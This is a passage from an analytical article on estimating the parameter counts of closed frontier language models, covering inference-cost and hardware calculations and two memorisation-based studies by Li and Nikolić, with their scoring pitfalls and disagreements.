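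Dividing a model among more chips shortens the time spent reading the weights but adds communication, because the chips have to combine partial results about four times in every layer. Erdil estimates that on eight H100s, each exchange takes about 9 microseconds, plus 4 microseconds to start the next calculation. For a model with 80 layers, this adds up to about 4 milliseconds per token. Even if reading and arithmetic took no time, the model could not generate more than about 240 tokens per second.

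Because of these delays, the best achievable speed of a dense model is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its size, so a model with four times the parameters runs at about half the speed. If a model with 8 billion parameters generates 400 tokens per second, one with 70 billion should generate about 135, and one with 405 billion about 56. Erdil found that these figures agreed with the speeds of leading providers on NVIDIA chips.

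### A one-trillion-parameter model on old and new hardware

Suppose an MoE model has 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, much like Kimi K2, and stores 60 KB per token of context. Each request has a context of 32,000 tokens, which takes up 1.9 GB.

The older machine is NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server with eight chips and 640 GB of memory. With 8-bit weights, the model needs 1,000 GB and does not fit. With 4-bit weights, it needs 500 GB, which leaves room for 72 requests.

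The newer machine is the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips connected by very fast links. NVIDIA lists 20 TB of memory and a total bandwidth of 576 TB per second. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* describes it as NVIDIA's top system for running models before the upcoming Vera Rubin generation.

The table compares the server with two ways of using the rack. In one, the rack handles as many requests as it can at the server's speed, and in the other it handles only 1,000 so that each runs faster. The costs assume $2 an hour for each H100 and $4 for each of the newer chips.

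| | H100 server | GB300 rack, same speed | GB300 rack, 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of memory holding weights | 78% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Requests at once | 72 | about 6,900 | 1,000 |
| Data read per pass | 0.64 TB | 13.7 TB | 2.4 TB |
| Time to read it | 24 ms | 24 ms | 4.2 ms |
| Tokens per second for each user | 42 | 42 | 238 |
| Tokens per second for each chip | 380 | 4,000 | 3,300 |
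| Cost per million output tokens | $1.47 | $0.28 | $0.34 |

At the same speed, each new chip produces over ten times as many tokens as an H100, though its bandwidth is only 2.4 times as high. The rest of the gain comes from batching. Weights make up less than 4% of what the chips read on the rack, but 78% on the old server, because it has no room for more requests to share them.

These figures are ideal because they leave out the time for arithmetic and communication. Erdil's communication delays for H100s would add about 3 milliseconds per pass on the server and 5 on the rack. The fastest set-up would then drop to about 110 tokens per second, and the other two would lose 12–17% of their speed. The calculation also slightly understates the server's speed, because a batch of 72 would leave about a fifth of the experts unread. Still, NVIDIA projects gains of a similar order for DeepSeek R1,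 with ten times the speed per user and five times the output per megawatt compared with the H100's generation.

### How hardware changes the economical size

An operator needs memory for contexts as well as weights. If the operator reserves half the memory for weights and stores each weight in 8 bits, an H100 server can hold a model with 320 billion parameters. The GB200 NVL72 rack, for which NVIDIA lists 13.4 TB of memory, can hold 6.7 trillion. Its successor, the GB300 rack, can hold 10 trillion, about 30 times as many as the H100 server. Storing each weight in 4 bits would double all three figures.

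A developer that firmly believed in larger models could therefore still have had good reason to shrink them in 2023 and 2024. Demand was surging, and a model with trillions of parameters would have been spread across several servers, where links between servers are slower than links within them. In Erdil's model, an H100 can receive 450 GB per second from chips in the same server but only 50 GB per second from other servers. Once racks were widely available, the developer could enlarge its models again without having changed its mind about the value of size.

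OpenAI's recent history fits this explanation. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* describes GPT-5.5 as the company's first new pretraining scale-up since GPT-4.5. SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI used a cluster of GB200 racks for the model's reinforcement learning and charged twice as much for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4. But OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait before scaling up pretraining again, such as the success of reasoning training.

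The hardware limit is also soft. DeepSeek and Moonshot released models with 671 billion and 1 trillion parameters when eight-chip servers were still standard. Erdil finds that placing different experts on different chips takes far less communication than splitting every layer across all the chips. Better hardware also makes small models cheaper to run, so a developer can use the savings for lower prices or longer reasoning instead of a larger model.

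### Estimating the size of GPT-4o

In December 2024, Erdil used the same kind of cost model to infer the sizes of OpenAI's models from their price and speed. OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100–150 tokens per second and charging $10 per million output tokens. The earlier GPT-4 Turbo reached at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. GPT-4o was probably a smaller model, since it was faster and much cheaper.

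Erdil estimated GPT-4o's size by calculating how fast and how cheaply OpenAI could serve scaled-down copies of GPT-4 on H200 chips at $3 an hour. A copy had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size to comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second at GPT-4o's price. GPT-4 reportedly has 1.8 trillion parameters, so this gives about 200 billion for GPT-4o, which Erdil says could easily be off by a factor of two.

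A rough calculation with the H100 figures gives a similar answer. A model generating 125 tokens per second takes 8 milliseconds per token, or 16 milliseconds per forward pass if each pass produces two tokens. Communication takes about 4 of those 16 milliseconds. In the other 12, eight H100s at three quarters of their peak bandwidth can read about 240 GB, which is 240 billion parameters at 8 bits each. If each pass produced only one token, the estimate would be about 80 billion parameters.

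The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is looser. Anthropic served it at about 60 tokens per second and charged $15 per million output tokens. Erdil thought that price might just cover the cost of serving the original GPT-4 with a highly optimised set-up. Anthropic presumably wanted a profit, so the model had to be considerably smaller than GPT-4. Its speed also held up well at contexts of 100,000 tokens. Erdil estimated about 400 billion parameters and called this a guess.

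Erdil gives several reasons why models shrank. The surge in demand after ChatGPT made running costs more important, which favoured overtraining and distillation. The change from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's also moved compute from parameters to data. Reasoning models generate many tokens the user never sees, so developers wanted each token to be fast and cheap. Finally, developers could spend compute generating better training text instead of training a larger model.

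The estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o could be off by more than a factor of two. Erdil scaled down GPT-4, so the estimate depends on an unconfirmed figure for that model and assumes that GPT-4o has the same sparsity. If GPT-4 had 280 billion active parameters, as reports suggest, a model an eighth the size with the same sparsity would have 35 billion. DeepSeek-V3, released the same month as Erdil's article, has 37 billion active parameters but 671 billion in total. GPT-4o could therefore have done about as much computation per token as Erdil thought while storing three times as many parameters, though reading the extra weights would have made it somewhat slower or more expensive to serve.

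### What can mislead the method

Models of known size show how large the errors can be. In the 2025 paper, Erdil calculates that an efficient set-up on H100s runs Llama 3.1 405B at 61 tokens per second and costs $1.31 per million tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has two thirds more parameters, but the calculated figures for it are 116 tokens per second and $1.10. Someone who applied the square-root rule to these speeds would conclude that DeepSeek-V3 was a dense model with about 112 billion parameters, which is a sixth of its total and three times its active count.

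There are other unknowns besides sparsity, and the table gives an example of each. The figures come from Erdil's paper, except for the batch-size experiment and the price of GPT-4.

| Unknown | How much it can matter |
|---|---|
| Profit margin | OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4, about 13 times the calculated cost of $4.53 on H100s |
| Quantisation (storing weights in fewer bits) | Going from 16 to 4 bits cuts the cost of Llama 3 70B from $0.70 to $0.23 and raises its speed by about half |
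| Batch size | Cost fell by a factor of 2.6 as simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48 |
| Speculative decoding | Llama 3.1 405B speeds up from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a similar cost |
| Hardware | Chips from the company Groq, with much faster memory, run models two to three times as fast as the fastest NVIDIA provider |

The batch-size result comes from an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues that *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites.

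Speculative decoding uses a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects, and a correction step keeps the output probabilities the same as if the large model had worked alone. If the large model accepts each token with probability 0.8 and the small model drafts five at a time, Erdil's formula gives about 3.4 tokens per pass. Outsiders can see the higher speed but not its cause, so if this technique doubled the large model's speed, the square-root rule would put its size at a quarter of the real figure.

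The same model can be sold at two prices and speeds. Dwarkesh Podcast describes "fast modes" that charge six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed, which Pope attributes mainly to smaller batches. An estimate based on speed would make the model seem about a sixth as large in fast mode as in normal mode, while one based on price would make it seem six times as large.

Companies also price long prompts differently. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI charges twice as much for input and one and a half times as much for output when a request to its GPT-5.6 models has more than 272,000 input tokens. Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. Epoch AI also found that the delay before two GPT-5.6 models began answering grew faster than the length of the prompt, while the Claude models behaved very differently. The two companies may therefore handle long contexts in different ways, which would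 make comparing their prices even less useful for estimating model size.

### Applying the method to 2026 models

A million output tokens cost $12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, but these prices are enough to test how narrow a range of size estimates the method can give.

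Suppose OpenAI serves GPT-5.6 Sol on GB300 chips at 60 tokens per second, the speed of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Each pass then takes 16.7 milliseconds. Communication takes about 5 milliseconds of that, which leaves each chip enough time to read 70 GB at three quarters of its peak bandwidth. If three quarters of the price is profit, serving a million tokens costs $7.50. At $4 per chip-hour, each chip has to handle about 2.5 requests at once to keep the cost that low. If each request has a context of 100,000 tokens, at 60 KB per token, the chip reads 15 GB of context per pass, which leaves 55 GB per chip for weights.

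The size estimate now depends on how many chips share the model. With eight chips, the weights come to 440 GB, or 440 billion parameters at 8 bits each. With all 72 chips, the estimate is about 4 trillion parameters. If each parameter takes 4 bits and speculative decoding yields two tokens per pass, it rises to 22 trillion. The table repeats the calculation for the other models, using the same speed and profit margin for each.

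| Model | Price per million output tokens | 8 chips, 8-bit weights | 72 chips, 8-bit weights | 72 chips, 4-bit weights, two tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $12 | 0.26 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 19 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | 0.42 trillion | 3.8 trillion | 22 trillion |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | 0.44 trillion | 4.0 trillion | 22 trillion |
| Claude Mythos 5 | $50 | 0.49 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 23 trillion |

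For each model, the highest estimate is roughly 50 to 70 times the lowest. Changing the speed or the profit margin would widen the range. Google runs Gemini on its own chips, so NVIDIA's figures are only a stand-in for Gemini. Price and speed alone can't rule out the top of the range, but it is unlikely because a developer would also have to train a model that large.

Price has surprisingly little effect on estimated size. Mythos 5 costs about four times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but within each column its estimated size is at most 1.9 times as large. Price and speed together indicate how many gigabytes of weights each chip reads per pass, but not how many chips share the model. That number could rise from 8 to 72 when developers moved from servers to racks. Eight was a reasonable assumption for a fast and cheap model in 2024, when Erdil made his estimates.

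Input prices give an equally loose upper limit on active parameters. SemiAnalysis lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens. Assuming the same profit margin and chip price, and chips that do useful arithmetic half the time, that price would cover the cost of running a model with up to 1.4 trillion active parameters. Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, has 104 billion active parameters.

Participants in online forums have made narrower guesses, including about 2 trillion total parameters for the GPT-5 series and 4 trillion for the Claude Opus 4 models. The GPT-5 guess is based largely on what would fit in the memory of an eight-chip server from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the one after the H100. With 4-bit weights, 2 trillion parameters take up 1 TB of the server's roughly 1.5 TB. The Opus guess is about double the GPT-5 one because of impressions of the models' relative quality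 and price. Another participant in the same discussion assumed that OpenAI still had to serve its models on older servers and guessed 300 to 900 billion parameters for the versions up to GPT-5.2. These guesses depend mostly on assumptions about hardware, so their agreement with another method would be only weak confirmation.

The prices offer little support for the idea that Anthropic's models grew while OpenAI held the size of its models fixed. In that case, one might expect Claude Opus 4.8 to cost clearly more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol cost slightly more than Opus, though Mythos 5 cost more than either. Differences in profit margin or hardware could easily hide the effect of size on price.

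## Size estimates from what a model remembers

A second way to estimate a closed model's size is to test how much it has memorised, which requires no assumptions about chips or prices. Parameters can hold only a limited amount of information, so a model that has memorised a great deal must have many of them. Li asks models obscure factual questions, while Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, has them continue famous texts. Nikolić's results led to the claim that Anthropic and Google are enlarging their models while OpenAI and Alibaba are not.

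### How much a parameter can store

The estimates of 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter that Li cites come from two earlier studies. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li got 2 bits using artificial facts. Morris and colleagues got 3.6 bits for GPT-style models, after separating memorised text from general patterns. At those rates, 1 trillion parameters could hold 220 to 400 billion facts the size of a founding year, which takes about 9 bits. A real model would hold fewer because it also needs parameters for language and reasoning.

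A model that has stored F bits of facts therefore needs at least F/3.6 parameters. The formula is useless when applied directly to a test, because answering 1,400 questions worth 9 bits each takes only 12,600 bits of knowledge, which would fit in 3,500 parameters.

The questions are useful only as a sample of what a model knows. A model that knows two thirds of a random selection of very obscure facts probably knows about two thirds of all equally obscure facts, of which there may be billions. Nobody has counted those facts, so researchers estimate a closed model's size by comparing its score with the scores of open models whose sizes are known. Limits on how much a model can store explain why larger models should remember more, but the size estimates come from this comparison.

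### Li's factual questions

The test has seven tiers of 200 questions each. Of the 1,400 questions, 557 come from the public database Wikidata, 345 ask about computer scientists, and GPT-5 wrote 401. Li wrote most of the rest by hand or took them from earlier versions. A tier 1 question asks for the capital of Norway, a tier 5 question asks when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, and a tier 7 question asks where a minor river in northern Russia ends. For full credit on a question about a computer scientist, the model has to name the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. The field alone earns half a point.

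Six "landmark" models determine each question's tier. A question is in tier 3, for example, if a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and a Qwen model with 7 billion does not. Tier 6 contains questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro gets right and Kimi K2.5 gets wrong, and none of the six can answer tier 7 questions. This method guarantees Gemini 3.1 Pro a high score on tier 6, so Li leaves the Gemini 3 family out of the size estimates, which means the test can't be used to check whether Google's newest models grew.

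Each tier best separates models within its own range of sizes. Averaged over all seven, the score rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of size. Li fitted this line to 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N)

Here N is the total number of parameters in billions, so a model with ten times the parameters scores about 15.9 percentage points higher. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solves for N:

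N = 10^((score − 0.242) / 0.159)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. The exponent is therefore 3.67, and the estimate is about 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion.

Working backwards like this magnifies small errors. A change of 5 points in the score doubles the estimate, and 5 points is about 66 of the 1,311 questions that Li kept after removing ambiguous ones. Li checked the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it.

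For MoE models, total parameters predict the score better than active parameters do, explaining 67% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.67) compared with 41%. This is consistent with a model storing facts across all its experts. Part of the difference may arise because active counts vary less between models, which by itself lowers R².

The R² for all 93 models is much higher, at 0.91, partly because their sizes vary so widely. Almost any test of knowledge can distinguish a model with 1 billion parameters from one with 1 trillion. Estimating the size of closed frontier models probably requires distinguishing between large MoE models, which is harder.

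Some of the errors on models of known size are very large.

| Model | Actual size | Li's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 642 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 181 billion |
| Hermes 4 405B | 405 billion | 58 billion |
| Hermes 3 405B | 405 billion | 22 billion |

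Without reasoning, V4-Pro's estimated size is about an eighth of V4-Flash's, though V4-Pro is actually more than five times as large. Li also excluded some models from the calibration because they refused too many questions or post-training had damaged their recall. Nobody can rule out the same problems in a closed model, so the prediction interval is probably too narrow.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.5

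The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, gave a much higher figure for GPT-5.5, and an outside reanalysis gave a much lower one.

| Version | Points for a wrong answer | Minimum score per tier | Estimate for GPT-5.5 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | −1 | 0 | 9.7 trillion | 3.2–29 trillion |
| Outside reanalysis | −1 | none | 1.5 trillion | 0.26–8.3 trillion |
| Revised version | 0 | not needed | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |

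Two outside researchers reproduced the original results and found that Li's code raised negative tier scores to zero, although Li had written that it did not. This affects small models because they often guess. Google's Gemma 3 4B, for example, answered 3% of tier 6 questions correctly and 91% incorrectly. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, its score is −88%, which the code raises to 0%.

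The floor raises Gemma's overall score from about −31% to 22%, but GPT-5.5's only from 66% to 74%, so the gap between them shrinks from 97 points to 52. Many small models' scores rise in the same way, which flattens the fitted line. Each extra point at the top then represents a larger increase in size, so the size estimates for the best models rise sharply.

The researchers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or incorrect, mostly because several people or places shared a name. These included a quarter of the questions about computer scientists. Li later ran a separate check and removed 89 questions, which changed the estimates for individual frontier models by less than 5%, a much smaller effect than the floor had.

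Li accepted the criticism and, in a public reply, listed estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring and on which open models were used to fit the line. Li wrote that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models, and admitted to posting the paper despite knowing it was premature.

The revised paper does not penalise wrong answers, so no score can be negative and the floor no longer matters. This is simpler, but it favours models that guess. The release also still contains inconsistencies. Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026), the software guide from Li's employer, gives a line with a slope of 0.149 and an intercept of 0.218. The guide may be out of date, but anyone who used that line would estimate about 12 trillion parameters from GPT-5.5's score of 82.6%, more than twice the paper's figure.

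GPT-5.5 also scored higher than every open model used to fit the line (the best reached 77.3%), so the estimate assumes that the line continues beyond the data. The three results make a size in the trillions more likely than one in the hundreds of billions, but they do not support any particular figure.

### Refusals

Anthropic's models often decline to answer when they are unsure, and the revised scoring counts a refusal as not knowing the answer. The clearest example is Claude Sonnet 4, which refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15%. Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% overall, compared with 72.6% for the older model. Taken literally, these scores would mean Anthropic had cut Sonnet from 1.1 trillion parameters to 49 billion in a single generation.

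Li's estimates for Claude Opus without reasoning are just as erratic: 892 billion parameters for version 4.5, about 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the later decline to refusals and treats these figures as lower bounds.

The published scores give a rough idea of how much refusals could affect the size estimates. On tier 5, Opus 4.8 answered 41% of the questions correctly and only 4% wrongly, and declined most of the rest. If it had done as well on the questions it declined as on the ones it answered, its overall score would be about 84%, and its estimated size would rise from 236 billion to 5.4 trillion parameters. The same adjustment raises GPT-5.5's estimate only from 4.7 to 5.0 trillion, because GPT-5.5 rarely declines.

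The adjustment is too generous, since a model is more likely to decline questions it can't answer. It also leaves the fitted line unchanged, even though some open models refuse questions too. Still, it shows the test can't establish that GPT-5.5 is larger than Opus 4.8.

A penalty for wrong answers has a similar effect, because it lowers the scores of models that guess. The table shows Li's estimates, in trillions of parameters, under different penalties. The estimates with a penalty use the floor.

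| Points for a wrong answer | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.54 |
| −0.5 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| −1 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| −2 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

GPT-4.1 looks four times as large as Opus 4.7 under the first rule and slightly smaller under the last. The line's fit to the open models doesn't show which rule is right, because it is about equally good under all four (R² between 0.91 and 0.94).

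### Training text

A model's recall also depends on how often each fact appears in its training text. In a sample of 78 Wikidata questions, Li found that the number of models that answered correctly correlated with the number of visits to the entity's Wikipedia page (a correlation of 0.77). Models were better than an entity's prominence would suggest at recalling the founding years of journals, perhaps because citations and library records repeat such details, and worse at recalling the founding years of towns. A developer that trains on more reference works, or repeats them more often, could therefore raise a model's score without adding parameters.

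Training can also remove most factual recall without changing a model's size. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text so that they would rely on documents instead of memory. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained this way scored 3.8% on LAMA, a test of factual recall, compared with 40.3% for the same model with ordinary training. An ordinary model with 135 million parameters scored 12.5%, so a size estimate based on recall would have ranked the 3-billion-parameter model below it.

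This intervention was deliberate and extreme, and no frontier developer is known to have done the same. But developers that expect their models to search the web have less reason to train them on obscure facts. If they do less of that training, size estimates based on recall will increasingly be too low.

### Nikolić's famous texts

Nikolić tries to avoid differences in training data by using texts that every developer's data should contain. The 37 texts include *Hamlet*, the Bible, *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution. Each model sees a passage of 4 to 24 words and has to give the next word. Nikolić tests six passage lengths, with 100 random positions for each text and length. He asks each question in five ways and counts it as correct if any attempt gives the right word.

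The baseline is a model's accuracy at predicting words in four obscure recent texts, which it is unlikely to have memorised. For each famous text, Nikolić records the model's accuracy and its improvement over this baseline. With 37 texts, six lengths and two measures, that gives 444 numbers per model.

One of the study's two methods turns these numbers into a size estimate. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the numbers that varies most between models. Nikolić assumes that this combination, z, mainly reflects size, and fits a curve to 19 dense open-weight models:

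size in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

Each increase of 1 in z multiplies the estimated size by about 1.9. When Nikolić left out each dense model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size, so half the estimate serves as a lower bound.

The other method compares models in pairs. For each of the 37 texts, Nikolić averages the difference in accuracy between the two models. If neither model were better, positive and negative differences would be equally likely, so the test flips the signs of the differences and checks how often the total is as large as the real one. If this happens less than 5% of the time, Nikolić concludes that the more accurate model is larger. About 91% of these conclusions were correct for the dense models. The lower bound on a closed model's size is the size of the largest dense model it clearly beats.

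Nikolić reports the higher of the two bounds. The pairwise bound can only equal the size of a reference model, and no reference model has between 124 and 405 billion parameters, or more than 405 billion. The only two at 405 billion, Hermes 3 and Hermes 4, are fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model, so the top of the scale depends on a single base model. The two Hermes models are also the ones that did so badly on Li's test.

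Nikolić then tested 16 open MoE models and reported that every lower bound was valid. The bounds were usually very cautious, some as low as 11% of the actual size, but one appears to be too high. Nikolić lists WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters (8 × 22) and gives it a bound of 151 billion. But its eight experts share the model's other parameters, so the total is less than 176 billion. WizardLM-2 is a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, which Li lists at 141 billion, 10 billion below the bound.

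### Testing the claim of two strategies

The highest bound among the closed models is 433 billion parameters, for Claude Opus 4.6. The two Claude Sonnet models and Gemini 3 Flash each get 405 billion. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all get 111 billion, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max gets 104 billion. Nikolić infers a "strict parameter ceiling" from the equal results for the three OpenAI models.

Models with the same bound can differ greatly in size. Four of the open MoE models also get a bound of 111 billion parameters, although their real sizes range from 397 billion to 1 trillion.

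| Model | Lower bound | Point estimate | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 111 billion | 156 billion | 397 billion |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 111 billion | 118 billion | 400 billion |
| ERNIE 4.5 VL | 111 billion | 141 billion | 424 billion |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 111 billion | 198 billion | 1 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 122 billion | undisclosed |
| GPT-4o | 111 billion | 139 billion | undisclosed |
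| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 163 billion | undisclosed |

OpenAI's three models fall well within the range of the open models. If they are MoE models, GPT-5.4 could have several times as many parameters as GPT-4o and still have the same bound.

The point estimates are more informative than the bounds about whether a developer's models grew. Nikolić does not treat them as reliable sizes for MoE models, but they may still show relative size within a company, where models often have similar training data and designs. The 16 open MoE models include 11 pairs in which both models come from the same developer. In every pair, the ratio of the point estimates is within a factor of 1.7 of the ratio of the actual sizes. From GLM-4.5 to GLM-5, for example, the estimate grows by a factor of 1.9 and the actual size by a factor of 2.1. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the 11 pairs come from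 only four developers.

The next table applies this comparison to successive closed models in the same position in each company's range.

| Models compared | Point estimates | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3 Flash | 144 → 638 billion | 4.4 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite → 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36 → 207 billion | 5.8 times |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku → Haiku 4.5 | 51 → 99 billion | 1.9 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Sonnet 4.6 | 572 → 563 billion | none |
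| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.4 | 122 → 163 billion | 1.3 times |
| GPT-4.1 mini → GPT-5.4 mini | 21 → 21 billion | none |
| Qwen3.5 Flash → Qwen3.6 Flash | 25 → 32 billion | 1.3 times |

The evidence for growth is strongest for Google. The estimated sizes of both its smaller lines rise by more than the errors in the open pairs would explain. The bound for Gemini Flash rises from 104 to 405 billion parameters. The gap between reference models could have exaggerated that increase, but the point estimates rise by a similar factor. Using more parameters on each token, or different training text, could also explain some of the increase. The study has no estimates for Google's largest models because it leaves out Gemini Pro, whose reasoning users can't turn off.

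For Anthropic, the study mostly shows that the models are large. Sonnet's estimated size did not change from version 4 to 4.6, and only Haiku appears to have grown. Nikolić tested only one Opus model, so the study can't show whether Anthropic's largest line grew. The study also includes only one Qwen Max model, so it is weak evidence that Alibaba's flagship stopped growing.

The results for OpenAI are consistent with little growth between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, but the estimate for GPT-5.3 is above the supposed ceiling. Its point estimate is 435 billion parameters, more than 2.5 times GPT-5.4's, and its lower bound is 217 billion. This weakens the claim of a fixed size, because either OpenAI's models varied considerably in size or something other than size had a large effect on the result.

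Li's results suggest that OpenAI's models grew with GPT-5.5, which Nikolić did not test. GPT-5.5 scores 10.3 points higher than GPT-5.4, which corresponds to 4.4 times as many parameters, but it also declines fewer questions. Applying the same generous adjustment for refusals as for Opus 4.8 gives 2.0 trillion parameters for GPT-5.4 and 5.0 trillion for GPT-5.5, a factor of 2.5. Better training text could account for some of that difference too. Still, the result fits SemiAnalysis' report that GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's first pretraining scale-up since GPT-4.5.

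### Shared mistakes

If OpenAI had only given the same base model new post-training for each release, the size would usually have stayed the same. Li looks for signs of this in the models' mistakes. Two versions of one model often invent the same wrong answer about an obscure fact, which unrelated models rarely do. Li takes the questions that both models get wrong and calculates how often their wrong answers match.

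GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro share 56% of their mistakes, which suggests a common base model. Consecutive releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 share less than 10%, about what Li finds for unrelated models. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 share 89%, and Anthropic described 4.1 as a post-training update. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 share none. This suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic both changed or retrained their base models between some releases with similar names, so they could have changed the size too.

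The samples are small, with 9 shared questions for Opus 4 and 4.1, and 15 for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. At least one result is also puzzling, because GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 come from different companies but share 38% of their mistakes, above the 30% that Li treats as a sign of a common base. Similar training data could explain this match, but it could also produce misleading matches between other models. A low share could mean either that a model is completely new or that the developer trained an existing one much further.

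### Where the two methods disagree

The table compares results, in billions of parameters, for models that appear in both studies. The last column's figures for GPT-4o, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 come from applying Li's formula to the published scores.

| Model | Nikolić's lower bound | Nikolić's point estimate | Li's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 111 | 139 | 390 |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 | 122 | 2,200 |
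| GPT-5.3 | 217 | 435 | 1,100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 | 163 | 1,100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 | 99 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 405 | 572 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 | 563 | 766 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 | 866 | 1,300 |

The two methods often rank OpenAI and Anthropic models in opposite orders. GPT-4.1 has the largest estimate in Li's column but almost the smallest in Nikolić's. GPT-5.4 is larger than Sonnet 4.6 according to Li, but less than a third of its size according to Nikolić.

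Some of the disagreement comes from the reference models. Nikolić's curve uses only dense models, and its estimates for the open MoE models, except WizardLM-2, are 20–67% of their total size. If the same is true of GPT-5.4, its point estimate of 163 billion parameters implies a total of about 240 to 820 billion, which overlaps with Li's interval, which starts at 334 billion. The same correction gives 1.3 to 4.4 trillion for Opus 4.6, which is compatible with Li's result.

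The correction gives at most about 620 billion parameters for GPT-4.1, still below Li's interval, which starts at 677 billion. Li's scoring favors GPT-4.1 because it almost never declines a question. Developers may also have trained their models not to reproduce long passages from books, which could make them worse at supplying the next word. Nikolić assumes that no developer has deliberately suppressed such recall. If OpenAI did this more than Anthropic, Nikolić's method would underestimate the size of OpenAI's models.

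For Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, Nikolić's bounds are higher than Li's estimates, most likely because refusals lowered Li's estimates. A model is unlikely to refuse to complete a sentence from *Hamlet*, as in Nikolić's test.

Nikolić's main check on the training data also can't show whether one company trained on the texts more often than another. Famous texts that are easy for one model tend to be easy for others, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the texts' relative popularity is similar in every company's data. But if a company trained on all 37 texts twice as often, the ranking would stay the same and accuracy would rise on every text, so its models would look larger than they are.

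### What a better test needs

A better test would start with larger reference models. Li's calibration stops at 1.6 trillion parameters, and Nikolić's at 405 billion. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), it is by far the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. If Li's line continues that far, K3 should score about 79%, with a 90% range of roughly 71–87%. A score well outside that range would show that the line can't be trusted for models such as GPT-5.5. Nikolić's method also needs MoE reference models with different sparsities, since the newest frontier models are unlikely to be dense.

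Researchers would also have to separate refusals from ignorance. They could report one estimate that counts every refusal as ignorance and another that gives credit for some refusals, or they could use multiple-choice questions and correct for guessing. Pine AI lists a planned or experimental second version of Li's test that includes an interval for refusals, a set of held-out questions, and notes on how easily an operator could manipulate its own estimate. Held-out questions would help guard against a developer training a small model on the public ones to make it look much larger.

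Researchers should fix the scoring rules before they look at the closed models. Rules that fit the open models in Li's paper almost equally well give very different size estimates for GPT-4.1 and Claude, so researchers could otherwise choose the rule that produces the ranking they expect.

To test the claim that there are two strategies, researchers should run both kinds of test on several generations of each product line, including the largest models. If both tests showed a large increase within the same line, and the newer model did not simply refuse less, growth in model size would be a much more convincing explanation. Even then, researchers would need to compare open models of the same size trained on different text to learn how much of the increase could come from data.

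## What developers have disclosed about their models' sizes

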